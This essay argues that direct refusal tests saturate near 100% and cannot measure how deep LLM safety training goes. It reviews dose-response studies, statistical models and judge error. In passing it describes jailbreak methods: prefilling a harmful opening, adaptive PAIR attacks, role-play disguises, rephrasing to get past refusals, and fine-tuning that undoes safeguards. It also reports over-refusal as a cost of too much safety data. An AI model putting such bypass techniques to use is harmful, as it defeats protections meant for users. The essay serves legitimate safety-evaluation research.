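# Why direct refusal tests cannot measure how deep safety training goes, and what can

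## What does a direct refusal test measure, and what is the depth of safety training?

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, and safety training teaches it not to help people do harm. The usual check on that training is a direct refusal test. Researchers give the model a list of plainly harmful requests, once each, with no disguise or manipulation, and calculate its refusal rate, which is the share of requests it declines. A rate near 100% means that the model refuses almost all harmful requests made openly. The rate doesn't measure the depth of the safety training, which is how much harder someone would have to try to make the model comply.

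### How a model learns to refuse

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous quantity of text. It acquires grammar, facts and a fair amount of knowledge that people could misuse, but not much of a habit of refusing. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the pretrained version of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, and 68.6% of its answers were harmful.

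Safety training comes later, in post-training, and usually combines two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of requests paired with good answers. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, built such examples from 2,000 questions that hired workers had written to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies. They had GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, write safe answers, most of which were refusals, and reviewed the results by hand. In the best-known form of preference training, the second method, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system built on human judgments rates them, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. Both methods adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes.

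These refusals mostly begin with the same few words. On the same 330 instructions, the safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Google's Gemma-7B-1.1-IT opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. The opening matters because a model writes one token at a time and each token depends on those before it. Qi and colleagues took the pretrained Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training, and started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. A few opening words were therefore enough to produce nearly all the reduction in harmful answers that we would attribute to safety training based on a refusal test.

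### From a list of prompts to a percentage

*SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the whole procedure. The researchers wrote 100 short prompts that almost any model should refuse. A typical one, paraphrased, asks for an email that would trick its reader into giving something away. They sent each prompt to the model unmodified. Three trained annotators then read each reply alongside its prompt and, following written guidelines, labeled it safe or unsafe, with the majority deciding the final label. With 100 prompts, each unsafe reply lowers the safety score by one percentage point.

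They tested 15 models this way. Without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer can place ahead of a conversation, Claude 2.1 and Llama2 (13B) gave no unsafe replies, Mistral (7B) gave 49 and Dolly v2 (12B) gave 69. Adding a system prompt that stressed safety lowered the average share of unsafe replies across the 15 models from 25% to 16%, without any retraining. The percentage therefore depends on the setup as well as the model, so models have to be compared in the same setup.

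The score also depends on the judge, meaning the person, rule or model that decides whether a reply is harmful or counts as a refusal. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) scored the same replies to 200 unsafe prompts by hand, by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and by asking GPT-4. For Mistral's 7B model with a protective system prompt, the human annotators found 87.5% full refusals and another 9% partial ones. The phrase search gave 67%, and GPT-4 gave 67.5% full refusals and 1% partial. For GPT-4's own replies, the full refusal rate was 97.5% by hand, 96% by phrase search and 88% by GPT-4. The ranking of the models came out much the same under each method, so the choice of judge matters less when telling a model that often complies with unsafe prompts from one that rarely does. But when models all score within a few points of the top, changing the judge can move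 the score more than changing the model.

Four prompt sets turn up again and again in this work, and researchers built only one of them purely as a direct test.

- **AdvBench** comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which describes 500 harmful instructions and a separate collection of 500 harmful strings. Its purpose was to measure attacks. The paper notes that most safety-trained models already decline the material if someone asks for it directly. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, counted 520 instructions in the set, all written by a language model, and found that 24 of them ask for bomb-making instructions.
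- **SimpleSafetyTests** is the handwritten set of 100, with 20 prompts in each of five areas: suicide, self-harm and eating disorders; physical harm; illegal items; scams and fraud; and child abuse. Half are questions and half are commands.
- **HarmBench**, by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, has 400 text items. The 200 "standard" ones are self-contained requests modelled partly on AdvBench. Another 100 come with a passage of context, and 100 ask for copyrighted text.
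- **XSTest** pairs 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous with 200 unsafe ones. Röttger and colleagues made the unsafe prompts by small edits, so that a question about killing a Python process, say, becomes one about killing a person. They wanted to catch models that refuse too much, and added the harmful half to expose models that comply with everything.

Some HarmBench items test whether a model reproduces copyrighted text. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* that this depends mostly on what the model memorised in training, and much less on whether it recognises a harmful request and declines. An average over all 400 items therefore mixes memory with refusal. Only the 200 standard items fit the description of a direct refusal test.

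### Declining, doing no harm, and being hard to break

People often read a refusal rate as a measure of safety in general. That reading runs together three properties that can come apart.

A model can say it declines a request and still give a harmful answer. Röttger and colleagues found replies that refuse in the first sentence and answer in the second, and Mazeika and colleagues made recognizing this pattern one of the checks that any judge for HarmBench should pass. A search for refusal phrases always fails this check because it detects only the apology, not the answer that follows.

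A model can also avoid harm without refusing. Some of the safe replies in SimpleSafetyTests explained the danger or offered support to the person asking, and some recent training aims for this kind of reply. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method OpenAI used for GPT-5, which rewards each answer by multiplying a score for helpfulness by a score for safety, both between 0 and 1. A clearly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a safe answer gets more if it offers something useful, such as general information or an alternative. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a broader move in post-training research from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives. A test that counts only refusals would mark some of these safe answers as failures. This should make little difference for plainly harmful requests, because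 OpenAI's method still trains the model to refuse when no part of the request is safe to fulfil.

Then there are replies that are harmless because they are useless. Souly and colleagues designed a judge that takes this into account. It records whether the model refused, rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing the reply was, rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1, and computes

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

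A refusal scores 0. A reply that does not refuse but rates 2 for specificity and 3 for conviction scores (0.25 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.38. The rubric leans towards finding harm, since a judge unsure between 4 and 5 must give a 5, according to the version reprinted in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026). Even so, when Souly and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of 1,361 replies, many of them to disguised requests, their rubric overstated harm by an average of only 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale. Phrase matching overstated it by 0.48.

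Measuring how hard a model is to break requires pressure, meaning something applied to make the model comply. A direct refusal test applies none, and a better list or a better judge doesn't change that. Yuan and colleagues give an example of how little pressure it can take. They asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse, for technical details about igniting fireworks material. The model answered fully when the request was phrased as a dry engineering calculation, but refused outright when a slightly more suspicious phrasing asked for the same information. A test that used only suspicious phrasings would have given o3 a perfect score.

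Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge that a result of 0% unsafe replies shows only that their test found no risk. Failure is more informative, because a model that answers such blunt requests unsafely will probably answer subtler ones unsafely too. The test works well as a screen for models with little or no safeguarding.

### Dose and ceiling

Finding out what additional safety training achieves is a different task from screening. It requires a dose-response study, a design borrowed from pharmacology, in which researchers train otherwise identical models on different amounts of safety data (the dose) and compare an outcome across them. Bianchi and colleagues added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples to the same 20,000 general-purpose ones, so safety examples made up between about 0.5% and about 9% of the mix. Researchers can also measure the dose in tokens or training steps,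 but the units are not interchangeable, since a model may train on the same examples several times. In one experiment, Yuan and colleagues instead kept the amount of safety training fixed and changed its kind. If both vary in a study, researchers cannot attribute the result to either one.

The difficulty with the outcome is a ceiling effect, in which most subjects score near the maximum, so real differences between them no longer change the score. Suppose an arithmetic test is so easy that half the class gets full marks. The test still identifies the pupils who have learned nothing, but it cannot rank the good pupils, and if some of them study all summer and retake it, their marks will not change. *Measuring forgetting*, a review of research on long-term memory, warns that when healthy volunteers get everything right on the first test, a later test may understate how much they have forgotten,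 because they had more in memory than the first test could measure.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation as a benchmark's loss of the ability to reliably tell the top models apart, with scores close to the highest observed. It cautions that if the benchmark was valid, saturation can mean that the models have solved the task. That may well be true of declining undisguised requests. A model that turns down every item on several good lists has probably learned to decline such requests, and its high score doesn't mean the test is flawed. But the score doesn't show whether the model would hold firm against someone who keeps trying, which is a different task.

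### Depth as resistance to pressure

Depth is how much pressure a model's safe behaviour withstands before it fails. The kind of pressure depends on what the attacker controls. An attacker who can only send messages can reword them and retry. The natural measure is then the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer within a stated limit on attempts, money or hours. An attacker who controls how the reply starts can write its first tokens and let the model continue, which is known as prefilling. Plotting the failure rate against the number of prefilled tokens gives a prefilling depth curve. An attacker who has the weights can train the model further on harmful examples, and depth is then measured by the number of training steps it takes for the model's answers to cross a harm score fixed in advance.

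Qi and colleagues define depth more narrowly. They call safety training shallow if it changes the model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of its answer, and deep if the model can recover after a harmful beginning. They argue that shallowness helps explain several weaknesses, including how easily a little harmful fine-tuning undoes a model's refusals. If they are right, the three measures of depth should tend to rise and fall together. But they protected against prefilling and similar attacks by training on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, and used a separate method against fine-tuning, which limits how far further training can shift the first few tokens. Depth may therefore be three different properties: how much effort an attacker needs, how well the model recovers after a harmful beginning, and how much further training its refusals survive.

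Whether more safety training adds any kind of depth is an open question, and there is reason to doubt it. Supervised examples rarely include an answer that starts out harmful and then stops. In preference training, a model that already opens every answer to a harmful request with a refusal is almost never penalized for what it would have written after a different opening. Qi and colleagues conclude that the usual process contains no notion of depth. On that account, more of the same training mostly reinforces the same opening words. But a larger and more varied set of examples may also spread the effect further into the answer, or make the refusal harder to dislodge.

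Suppose one model is trained on 1,000 safety examples and another on 10,000, and each declines 99 out of 100 harmful requests. The refusal rate is the same whether the additional 9,000 examples did nothing or made the model ten times as hard to break. A developer has to decide which is more likely, because too much safety data makes models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, as Bianchi and colleagues found. Telling the two cases apart requires a measure that is not already near its maximum for both models.

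## How little safety training does it take to reach the ceiling?

A few hundred safety examples usually remove most of a model's harmful answers to plain requests, and after one or two thousand, a direct refusal test finds few left. Beyond that, adding examples barely lowers the measured harm, either because more training of the same kind no longer makes the model safer or because the test has reached its ceiling and can't detect further improvement. Most experiments that varied the number of examples can't distinguish between these explanations, though a few come close.

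### From a hundred examples to two thousand

The usual reference point is the experiment by Bianchi and colleagues, which used 100 to 2,000 safety examples to train three pretrained models: Meta's LLaMA 7B and 13B, and Falcon 7B. For comparison, they also trained a version of each model with no safety examples. They read the first 50 answers that this version of LLaMA 7B gave to a list of malicious instructions and judged 44 unsafe.

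To score answers automatically, they trained a small language model to predict a harm rating from 0 to 4, using conversations in which hired workers had tried to provoke a chatbot and then rated how harmful the result was. OpenAI's content moderation tool supplied a second score. On both scores, harm fell with as few as 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. Results were similar for all three models.

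Bianchi and colleagues' results don't show that safety training stops helping after 1,000 examples. As they say themselves, they tested direct questions and not attacks, and they expected expert attackers to get past their models. They stopped at 2,000 examples and didn't establish whether larger models would need the same number. Their harm scorer was also imprecise. It was trained only on attempts to provoke harm, so it often rated ordinary helpful answers as harmful. A second scorer, whose training also included 2,000 helpful answers, gave the same overall pattern, so the fall in harm is probably real. But an imprecise scorer can't reliably detect small improvements when harm is already low. The models were certainly still changing at 2,000 examples, where LLaMA 7B gave overcautious replies to more than half of a set of 50 harmless questions. Because the experiment didn't include attacks,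 it can't show whether the models were also becoming more resistant to them.

The format of safety examples may matter as well as their number. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on safety examples phrased as questions ("How do I...") and others on the same requests phrased as instructions ("Write a guide to..."). The models trained on questions complied with unsafe instructions more often than those trained on instructions.

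The ceiling is easier to see in newer models. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained four pretrained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 safety examples. They also varied the safe answers, which contained only a refusal, only an explanation, or both. Even with 256 examples, the models complied with at most 12% of direct harmful requests, and mostly with less than 5%. In the main setup, however, those 256 examples already made up a fifth of the training mix, a far larger share than Bianchi and colleagues ever used.

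Direct requests clearly left little room to measure further improvement in this case. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on bare refusals, complied with 3% of AdvBench requests after 256 examples and 1% after 2,048. Over the same range, the share of harmless but alarming-sounding XSTest prompts that it answered fell from 48% to 16%, so the extra data changed the model a great deal while its AdvBench score moved by only two points. Whether the model also became harder to break is unknown, because Kim and Kim report tests with jailbreaks, meaning prompts designed to get past safety training, only for the 256-example setup. Resistance to jailbreaks could still have improved beyond 256 examples, since the version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on refusals with explanations complied with 2% of AdvBench requests but failed on 19% of WildJailbreak, a set of requests that use role-play and other disguises.

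### The same doses under attack

To find out what a flat curve means, researchers need to measure the same models with and without pressure. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) did this in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, using the safety examples and harm scorer that Bianchi and colleagues had released. Starting from Llama 2 7B, they trained models on 20,000 general examples plus between 50 and 1,000 safety examples. They measured the average harm score on 700 harmful prompts and the attack success rate on SALAD-Bench, a benchmark that includes harmful requests already rewritten to get past a model's safeguards. Because a small random sample can be unrepresentative, they repeated the random draw ten times and averaged the results.

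| Safety examples added | Average harm score, direct requests (0 to 4) | Attack success rate, fixed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | about 58% |
| 50 | 2.16 | 50.7% |
| 100 | 1.84 | 38.7% |
| 150 | 1.48 | 27.4% |
| 250 | 0.95 | 14.4% |
| 350 | 0.75 | 10.5% |
| 500 | 0.64 | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 7.1% |

The harm score and the attack success rate fall and level off together. By 350 examples, the harm score had made 90% of its total drop at 1,000 examples, and the attack success rate had made 93%. If the harm score had leveled off only because it reached the bottom of its range, attack success should have kept falling, but it mostly stopped too. The last doubling of the number of examples lowered attack success from 8.7% to 7.1%, and the confidence intervals around those figures overlap. This is the best evidence in any of these experiments that safety itself can level off after a few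 hundred examples, though it covers only this kind of data and these attacks.

There are two reasons not to push that conclusion further. Both results depend on automated judges, which may mark some harmless answers as harmful, so 0.57 and 7.1% could be closer to the lowest scores a model could get than they look. The attacks were also fixed prompts that predate the models. An attacker who adapted to each model's answers might have found the 1,000-example model much harder to break than the 350-example one, or no harder at all.

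Pham and colleagues were mainly interested in which examples to use, and their results suggest that the choice matters most when there are few examples. With 100 random examples, attack success was 38.7%. With 100 examples that all showed a refusal and covered the different types of harm evenly, it was 31.4%. With 1,000 examples, it was 7.1% for the random set and 6.3% for the selected set.

### The worst answers and the average

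An average harm score can barely change while the most dangerous answers disappear. Meta's developers looked at this in 2023 while building Llama 2-Chat. They trained six versions of the model, each on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness samples plus 0, 1, 10, 25, 50 or 100% of a pool of about 100,000 safety samples. Each version responded to a set of safety test prompts. A reward model, the kind of scoring system used in preference training, then rated how safe each response was.

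As the developers added safety data, the mean safety score rose and the mean helpfulness score held steady. The distribution of safety scores was more informative than these means. Its left tail, made up of the least safe responses, gradually disappeared.

A made-up example shows why the tail deserves more attention than the mean. Suppose a model answers 1,000 prompts, and 950 answers score 0.9 for safety while 50 score 0.1. The mean is 0.86. If further training raises 40 of the 50 dangerous answers to 0.9, the mean rises only to about 0.89, although the number of dangerous answers has dropped by 80%. If training instead repairs none of them and only polishes the good answers, raising their scores to 0.94, the mean rises to about 0.90, which is slightly higher than when most of the dangerous answers were fixed.

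The difference matters more when there are attackers, because someone who wants a harmful answer looks for the prompts on which the model does worst rather than sampling its answers at random. A refusal rate counts the bad answers, which a mean does not, but it records each answer only as a pass or a fail, so it doesn't show when many answers barely pass.

Meta's result suggests that safety data can keep having an effect well past the first thousand examples. Its largest safety set had 50 times as many examples as that of Bianchi and colleagues but made up almost the same share of the training mix (about 10% and 9%), and nobody knows whether count or share matters more. The test prompts were somewhat adversarial, because Meta's annotators wrote them to draw out unsafe behaviour, but they did not adapt to the model. Meta also used its safety reward model both to train Llama 2-Chat and to score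 this experiment, and the reward model was trained on the same kind of human judgments as the training data. Higher scores may therefore partly reflect a closer fit to those judgments rather than greater safety in general.

### Extra training for models that already refuse

Developers of current models rarely start safety training from scratch. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues, 2025) examines how additional safety training affects models that have already had plenty of it. The four models tested were the 8B and 70B versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and the 7B and 72B versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

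Their dataset, Egida, contains 2,949 dangerous requests and many disguised versions of each, 61,830 items in all. They ran each model on the training portion, collected its unsafe answers, and paired each with a safe answer to the same request from a different model. They then trained the model on these pairs using direct preference optimization, a form of preference training that needs no separate reward model. Models that had given more unsafe answers had more pairs to learn from, so the largest training set ranged from 2,153 to 6,410 pairs, depending on the model. They tested the models only on topics and attack styles absent from the training data. This is a stricter test than most, since a model could otherwise do well by recognising the disguises it had trained on.

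Training on the full set lowered attack success by 10 to 30 percentage points, and most of the gain came from the first 2,000 pairs. The exception was Qwen-2.5-7B, which improved roughly linearly as the number of pairs grew, so at the largest number it was still getting safer and the measure could still detect the improvement. The point at which improvement levels off evidently depends on the model, but not mainly on its size. After 1,000 pairs, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than Qwen-2.5-72B. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues looked for a reason in the published accounts of how the two model families were built and found none.

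For the other three models, it's harder to say why the curve flattened. The models were close to saturation on two of the four test sets, which made the patterns there noisy. On one of these, the adversarial version of the ALERT benchmark, attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against each of the four models before the extra training began. So even an adversarial test can have a ceiling if models already withstand its attacks.

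The two harder sets left more room for improvement, so the slowdown after 2,000 pairs is more believable there. But even on unseen attacks, the most successful style still worked only about 5% of the time by the end, which again is near the floor. The judge was a language model, Llama Guard 3, which agreed with human raters on about 78% of answers. That is slightly more often than the raters agreed with one another, but too imprecise to settle differences of a point or two. I think some of the flattening is real and some of it comes from the tests.

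### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and safety training has to shape both. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) took a 7B model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output and trained it on 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 safe responses to harmful questions. They had wrapped most of the questions in known jailbreak templates.

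They tested the model with 50 harmful questions from AdvBench, asked in three ways: plainly, in a persuasive rewording, and through PAIR, an adaptive attack (one that adjusts to the model under test). In PAIR, a second language model revises the request based on the replies, and here it had up to three attempts.

Attack success was much lower with 1,000 examples than with 100, and Zhang and colleagues consider about 1,000 sufficient. However, their dose curve appears to plot the average of the plain questions and the two attacks. If the success rate for plain questions reached its minimum at 100 examples while PAIR's kept falling up to 2,000, the average would hide the difference. The experiment therefore can't show which of them caused the curve to level off.

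The content of the examples mattered a great deal. Before safety training, the average attack success rate was 63.3%. Training on 1,000 safe responses that DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its usual way lowered it only to 38%. Many of those responses refused the harmful core of a request but hesitated over whether to play along with the role or story around it. When the researchers prompted DeepSeek-R1 to refuse without hesitating, training on 1,000 of the resulting responses instead lowered the average to 6.7%.

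Zhang and colleagues also compared their model with two 7B models from other groups, this time reporting results on the plain questions separately. STAR1 was trained on 1,000 safety examples and RealSafe on 15,000. Neither gave a harmful answer to any of the 50 plain questions. Under PAIR, attack success was 42% for STAR1 and 8% for RealSafe. The number of examples may not explain this gap, because the two groups also used different data, and Zhang and colleagues' own model reached 12% with only 1,000 examples. That model gave harmful answers to two of the 50 plain questions, so it ranks below STAR1 on the direct test, even though PAIR broke STAR1 more than three times as often.

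### Dose and attack in the 2026 studies

An ideal dose-response study would report results for both direct requests and jailbreak attacks at every dose of safety training. Kim and Kim varied the dose but ran jailbreak tests at only one. Two other studies from 2026 also cover only part of this design.

In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of safety training and tested only disguised requests. They started with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which has weak safety training, and trained it on a fixed set of harmless examples plus 50 to 100 jailbreak prompts. They then counted explicit refusals on two sets of about 2,000 disguised requests. With randomly chosen training prompts, refusals on WildJailbreak rose from 125 to 461, with most of the increase between 50 and 60 prompts. On the other set, which combines several attack techniques, refusals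 rose from 169 to 905 without levelling off.

Even at the largest dose, the model explicitly refused fewer than half of the requests in either set. The count includes only outright refusals, so some of the other replies may also have been harmless. The refusal rate still had plenty of room to rise, and it kept rising noticeably with each additional ten prompts. The range of doses is too narrow to show where the increase would stop.

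Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, report both direct and attacked results, but for only one amount of safety training. They trained four versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,194 jailbreak prompts each. The prompts were either those that most often broke the original model or a random selection, and some versions also trained on harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. On ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests, attack success was 0.0% or 0.1% for all four. On WildJailbreak, which uses jailbreak prompts, it was 2.1%, 3.1%, 5.1% and 7.9%. The weakest version therefore failed almost four times as often as the strongest under attack, although their direct results were nearly identical.

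The experiment doesn't show how the amount of safety training affects the results, because all four versions had the same number of jailbreak prompts. It does show that models can tie at the ceiling of a direct test and still differ under pressure. Gupta and colleagues also ran into a ceiling on their tests with attacks. For a smaller 3B model, two of the training methods reduced attack success on WildJailbreak to about 1%, which they note left little room for the choice of prompts to make a difference.

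### The dose experiments side by side

The amounts of safety training below aren't directly comparable. Some models started with more safety training than others, and the same number of examples can be a tiny share of one training mix and most of another.

| Study | Doses | Outcome | Where the curve flattens | Pressure applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | 100 to 2,000 examples | Average harm score | Large reduction by 500 to 1,000 | None |
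| Meta's Llama 2 experiment | 0 to 100% of about 100,000 samples | Spread of safety scores from a reward model | Worst scores keep thinning out as the dose grows | Fixed prompts, some meant to provoke |
| Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues | Up to between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs, depending on the model | Attack success on unseen topics and attack styles | After about 2,000, except for Qwen-2.5-7B | Fixed attacks |
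| Zhang and colleagues | 100 to 2,000 examples | Attack success, apparently averaged over direct and attacked questions | About 1,000 | None, persuasive rewording, and an adaptive attack with up to three attempts |
| Pham and colleagues | 50 to 1,000 examples | Average harm score and attack success | Both after about 350 | None for the harm score, fixed attacks for attack success |
| Kim and Kim | 256 to 2,048 examples | Compliance with direct requests | Already near the floor at 256 | None |
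| Kang and colleagues | 50 to 100 jailbreak prompts | Explicit refusals of disguised requests | Slows after 60 on WildJailbreak, no plateau on the other set | Fixed attacks |

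## Why does a score near 100% hide differences between models?

Models can tie on direct requests and still differ under attack, as Gupta and colleagues' four versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct did. When models refuse nearly every direct request, large differences in how hard they are to break appear as only fractions of a percentage point in their refusal scores. Sampling noise and judging errors easily hide differences that small.

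### A simple model of strength and pressure

Suppose that each model has a safeguard of strength *s*, that each request arrives with pressure *p*, and that the chance of refusal depends only on the gap between them:

P(refusal) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − p)))

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When strength equals pressure, the model refuses half the time. Each extra unit of strength multiplies the odds of refusal (refusals divided by failures) by *e*, or about 2.7. A direct refusal test applies no pressure, so it measures the curve only at *p* = 0, where the curve is flat and near its top for every reasonably strong model.

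Take three imaginary models with strengths of 5, 7 and 9.

| Strength | Refusal rate at zero pressure | Refusal rate at pressure 7 | Chance of a perfect score on 100 direct prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3% | 12% | 51% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 50% | 91% |
| 9 | 99.99% | 88% | 99% |

At pressure 7, the weakest model gives in to 88 requests out of 100 and the strongest to 12. At zero pressure, their rates differ by less than one percentage point. The last column shows each model's chance of a perfect score, which is its refusal rate raised to the power of 100. Multiplying the three entries gives a 46% chance that all three models get a perfect score. When the models' scores do differ, it is usually by a single reply.

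The formula comes from item response theory, the branch of psychometrics that examiners use to estimate a pupil's ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. Here, strength corresponds to ability and pressure to difficulty. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) applied this version of the formula, called the Rasch model, to 79 language models. Using a new language model's replies to five prompts, the method predicted that model's attack success rate to within 12.5 percentage points on average. This is decent support for the shape of the curve, but the strengths of 5, 7 and 9 are only illustrations.

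*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted a slightly richer version to six safety benchmarks. This version gives each prompt its own slope, which describes how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. The information a prompt provides about a model's strength is the slope squared times P(1 − P), where P is the chance of a safe reply. P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half and almost zero when P is close to 1. For the model of strength 7, with a slope of 1, a prompt at pressure 7 provides about 275 times as much information as a direct one. A hundred direct prompts would give a standard error of about 3.3 units for its strength, which is larger than the two-unit gap between the imaginary models. A hundred prompts at pressure 7 would give a standard error of 0.2.

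On one of the benchmarks, 1,000 adversarial conversations written by people, 67 of 77 real models gave safe replies more than 95% of the time. Spagliardi and colleagues estimated their strengths at anywhere from 1.19 to 6.06. A plain count of failures already separates a model that scores 95.7%, which failed about 43 times, from one that scores 99.9%, which failed once. The fitted statistical model shows how large that difference may be on a scale that doesn't flatten at the top, but it can't separate two models that never failed.

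### How many prompts it would take

A model can get a perfect score on a short list of prompts and still have a substantial failure rate. If its true failure rate is *f*, it gets through *n* independent prompts without failing with probability (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for *f* gives the rule of three, which says that after no failures in *n* trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities* (2026) recounts how doctors use the same reasoning for complications that have not yet occurred.

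A model that refuses all 100 prompts in a test could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3%. In the logistic model, a 3% failure rate at zero pressure corresponds to a strength of 3.5, and a model with that strength would refuse only about 3% of requests at pressure 7. A perfect score on 100 prompts is therefore compatible with almost any refusal rate at that pressure.

Longer lists narrow the range slowly. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that no failures in 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.57%. A model at that limit would have a strength of about 5.2 and would still refuse only 14% of requests at pressure 7. Kaur defends such tests against critics who consider them nearly worthless, and the defence is sound but limited. A model that passes all 299 prompts in a test can be said with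 95% confidence to fail less than 1% of the time, which is useful if the worry is that it fails often.

Comparing two models that both fail rarely is harder. The usual formula for the number of prompts each model needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [f₁(1 − f₁) + f₂(1 − f₂)] / (f₁ − f₂)²

where f₁ and f₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For strengths of 5 and 7, the failure rates are 0.669% and 0.091%, so

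n = 7.85 × 0.00756 / 0.0000334 ≈ 1,800.

With that many prompts, the weaker model would fail about 12 times and the stronger one once or twice. The formula is only approximate when failures are this rare, so a careful study would use somewhat more prompts. Telling a model of strength 7 from one of strength 9 would take about 13,000 prompts per model. At pressure 7, about 20 prompts per model would be enough for either comparison.

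Giving both models the same prompts does not solve this problem. Pairing helps most if the stronger model fails only on prompts where the weaker one also fails, and even then, comparing strengths 5 and 7 would take about 1,350 prompts. With 100 prompts each, a difference would be significant under a standard exact test only if one model failed at least six times and the other never did, but the model of strength 5 fails less than once per 100 prompts on average.

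Current benchmarks are too short to compare models that rarely fail. Kaur calculated the chance that eight of them would detect a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. The chance was 22.6% for a list as long as AdvBench, 18.7% for one as long as HarmBench, and only 59.3% for the longest, which has 2,100 items. An 80% chance of detecting the drop would take 4,670 prompts per model, or 3,679 when testing for a change in only one direction. The benchmarks do better when failure is more common, and half of them have enough items at a starting rate of 8%.

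All these figures assume independent prompts, but many prompts are near-copies of one another. A model that refuses one request for bomb-making instructions will probably refuse the other 23 in AdvBench. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average size of a group of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. In one of Kaur's examples, with groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 100 prompts provide as much information as about 29 independent ones. The upper limit after a perfect score then rises from 3% to about 10%, and the number of prompts needed to separate strengths 5 and 7 rises from 1,800 to more than 6,000.

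### When the judge makes mistakes

Even an accurate judge makes errors that are large compared with the differences at the ceiling. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard relationship. If a judge catches a share q₁ of real failures and correctly passes a share q₀ of safe replies, then

measured failure rate = q₁f + (1 − q₀)(1 − f).

Suppose the judge gets 1% of replies wrong in each direction, so both shares are 0.99. The measured failure rates of the three imaginary models are then 1.66%, 1.09% and 1.01%, instead of the true 0.67%, 0.09% and 0.01%. For the model of strength 9, nearly 99% of the recorded failures are the judge's mistakes. This is a familiar problem when counting anything rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that when one item in a thousand breaks the rules, a false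 alarm rate of one in a thousand makes about half of all detections wrong.

If the judge errs equally often on both models, the false alarms mostly cancel when researchers subtract one score from the other. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, shows that the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by q₁ + q₀ − 1, which here is 0.98. But the false alarms still add noise, so researchers need many more prompts to detect the difference.

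| Models compared | Direct prompts, perfect judge | Direct prompts, judge wrong 1% of the time | Prompts at pressure 7, judge wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths 5 and 7 | about 1,800 | about 6,600 | about 20 |
| Strengths 7 and 9 | about 13,000 | about 274,000 | about 20 |

More prompts don't help if the judge's error rate differs between the models. In the example, the stronger model would look weaker if the judge's false alarm rate were 1% on the model of strength 5 and 1.6% on the model of strength 7. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest bias left over after correction can put the wrong one ahead.

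A judge's error rate quite likely differs between models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with human labels on replies from four models. The judges' accuracy varied with the model, the attack and the type of harm, and averaged only slightly better than chance. These replies were unusually hard to judge, because people labelled only those that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. Judges should do much better on ordinary refusals, but when models score near 100%, a difference of even half a percentage point between a judge's error rates on them is too large for a reliable comparison.

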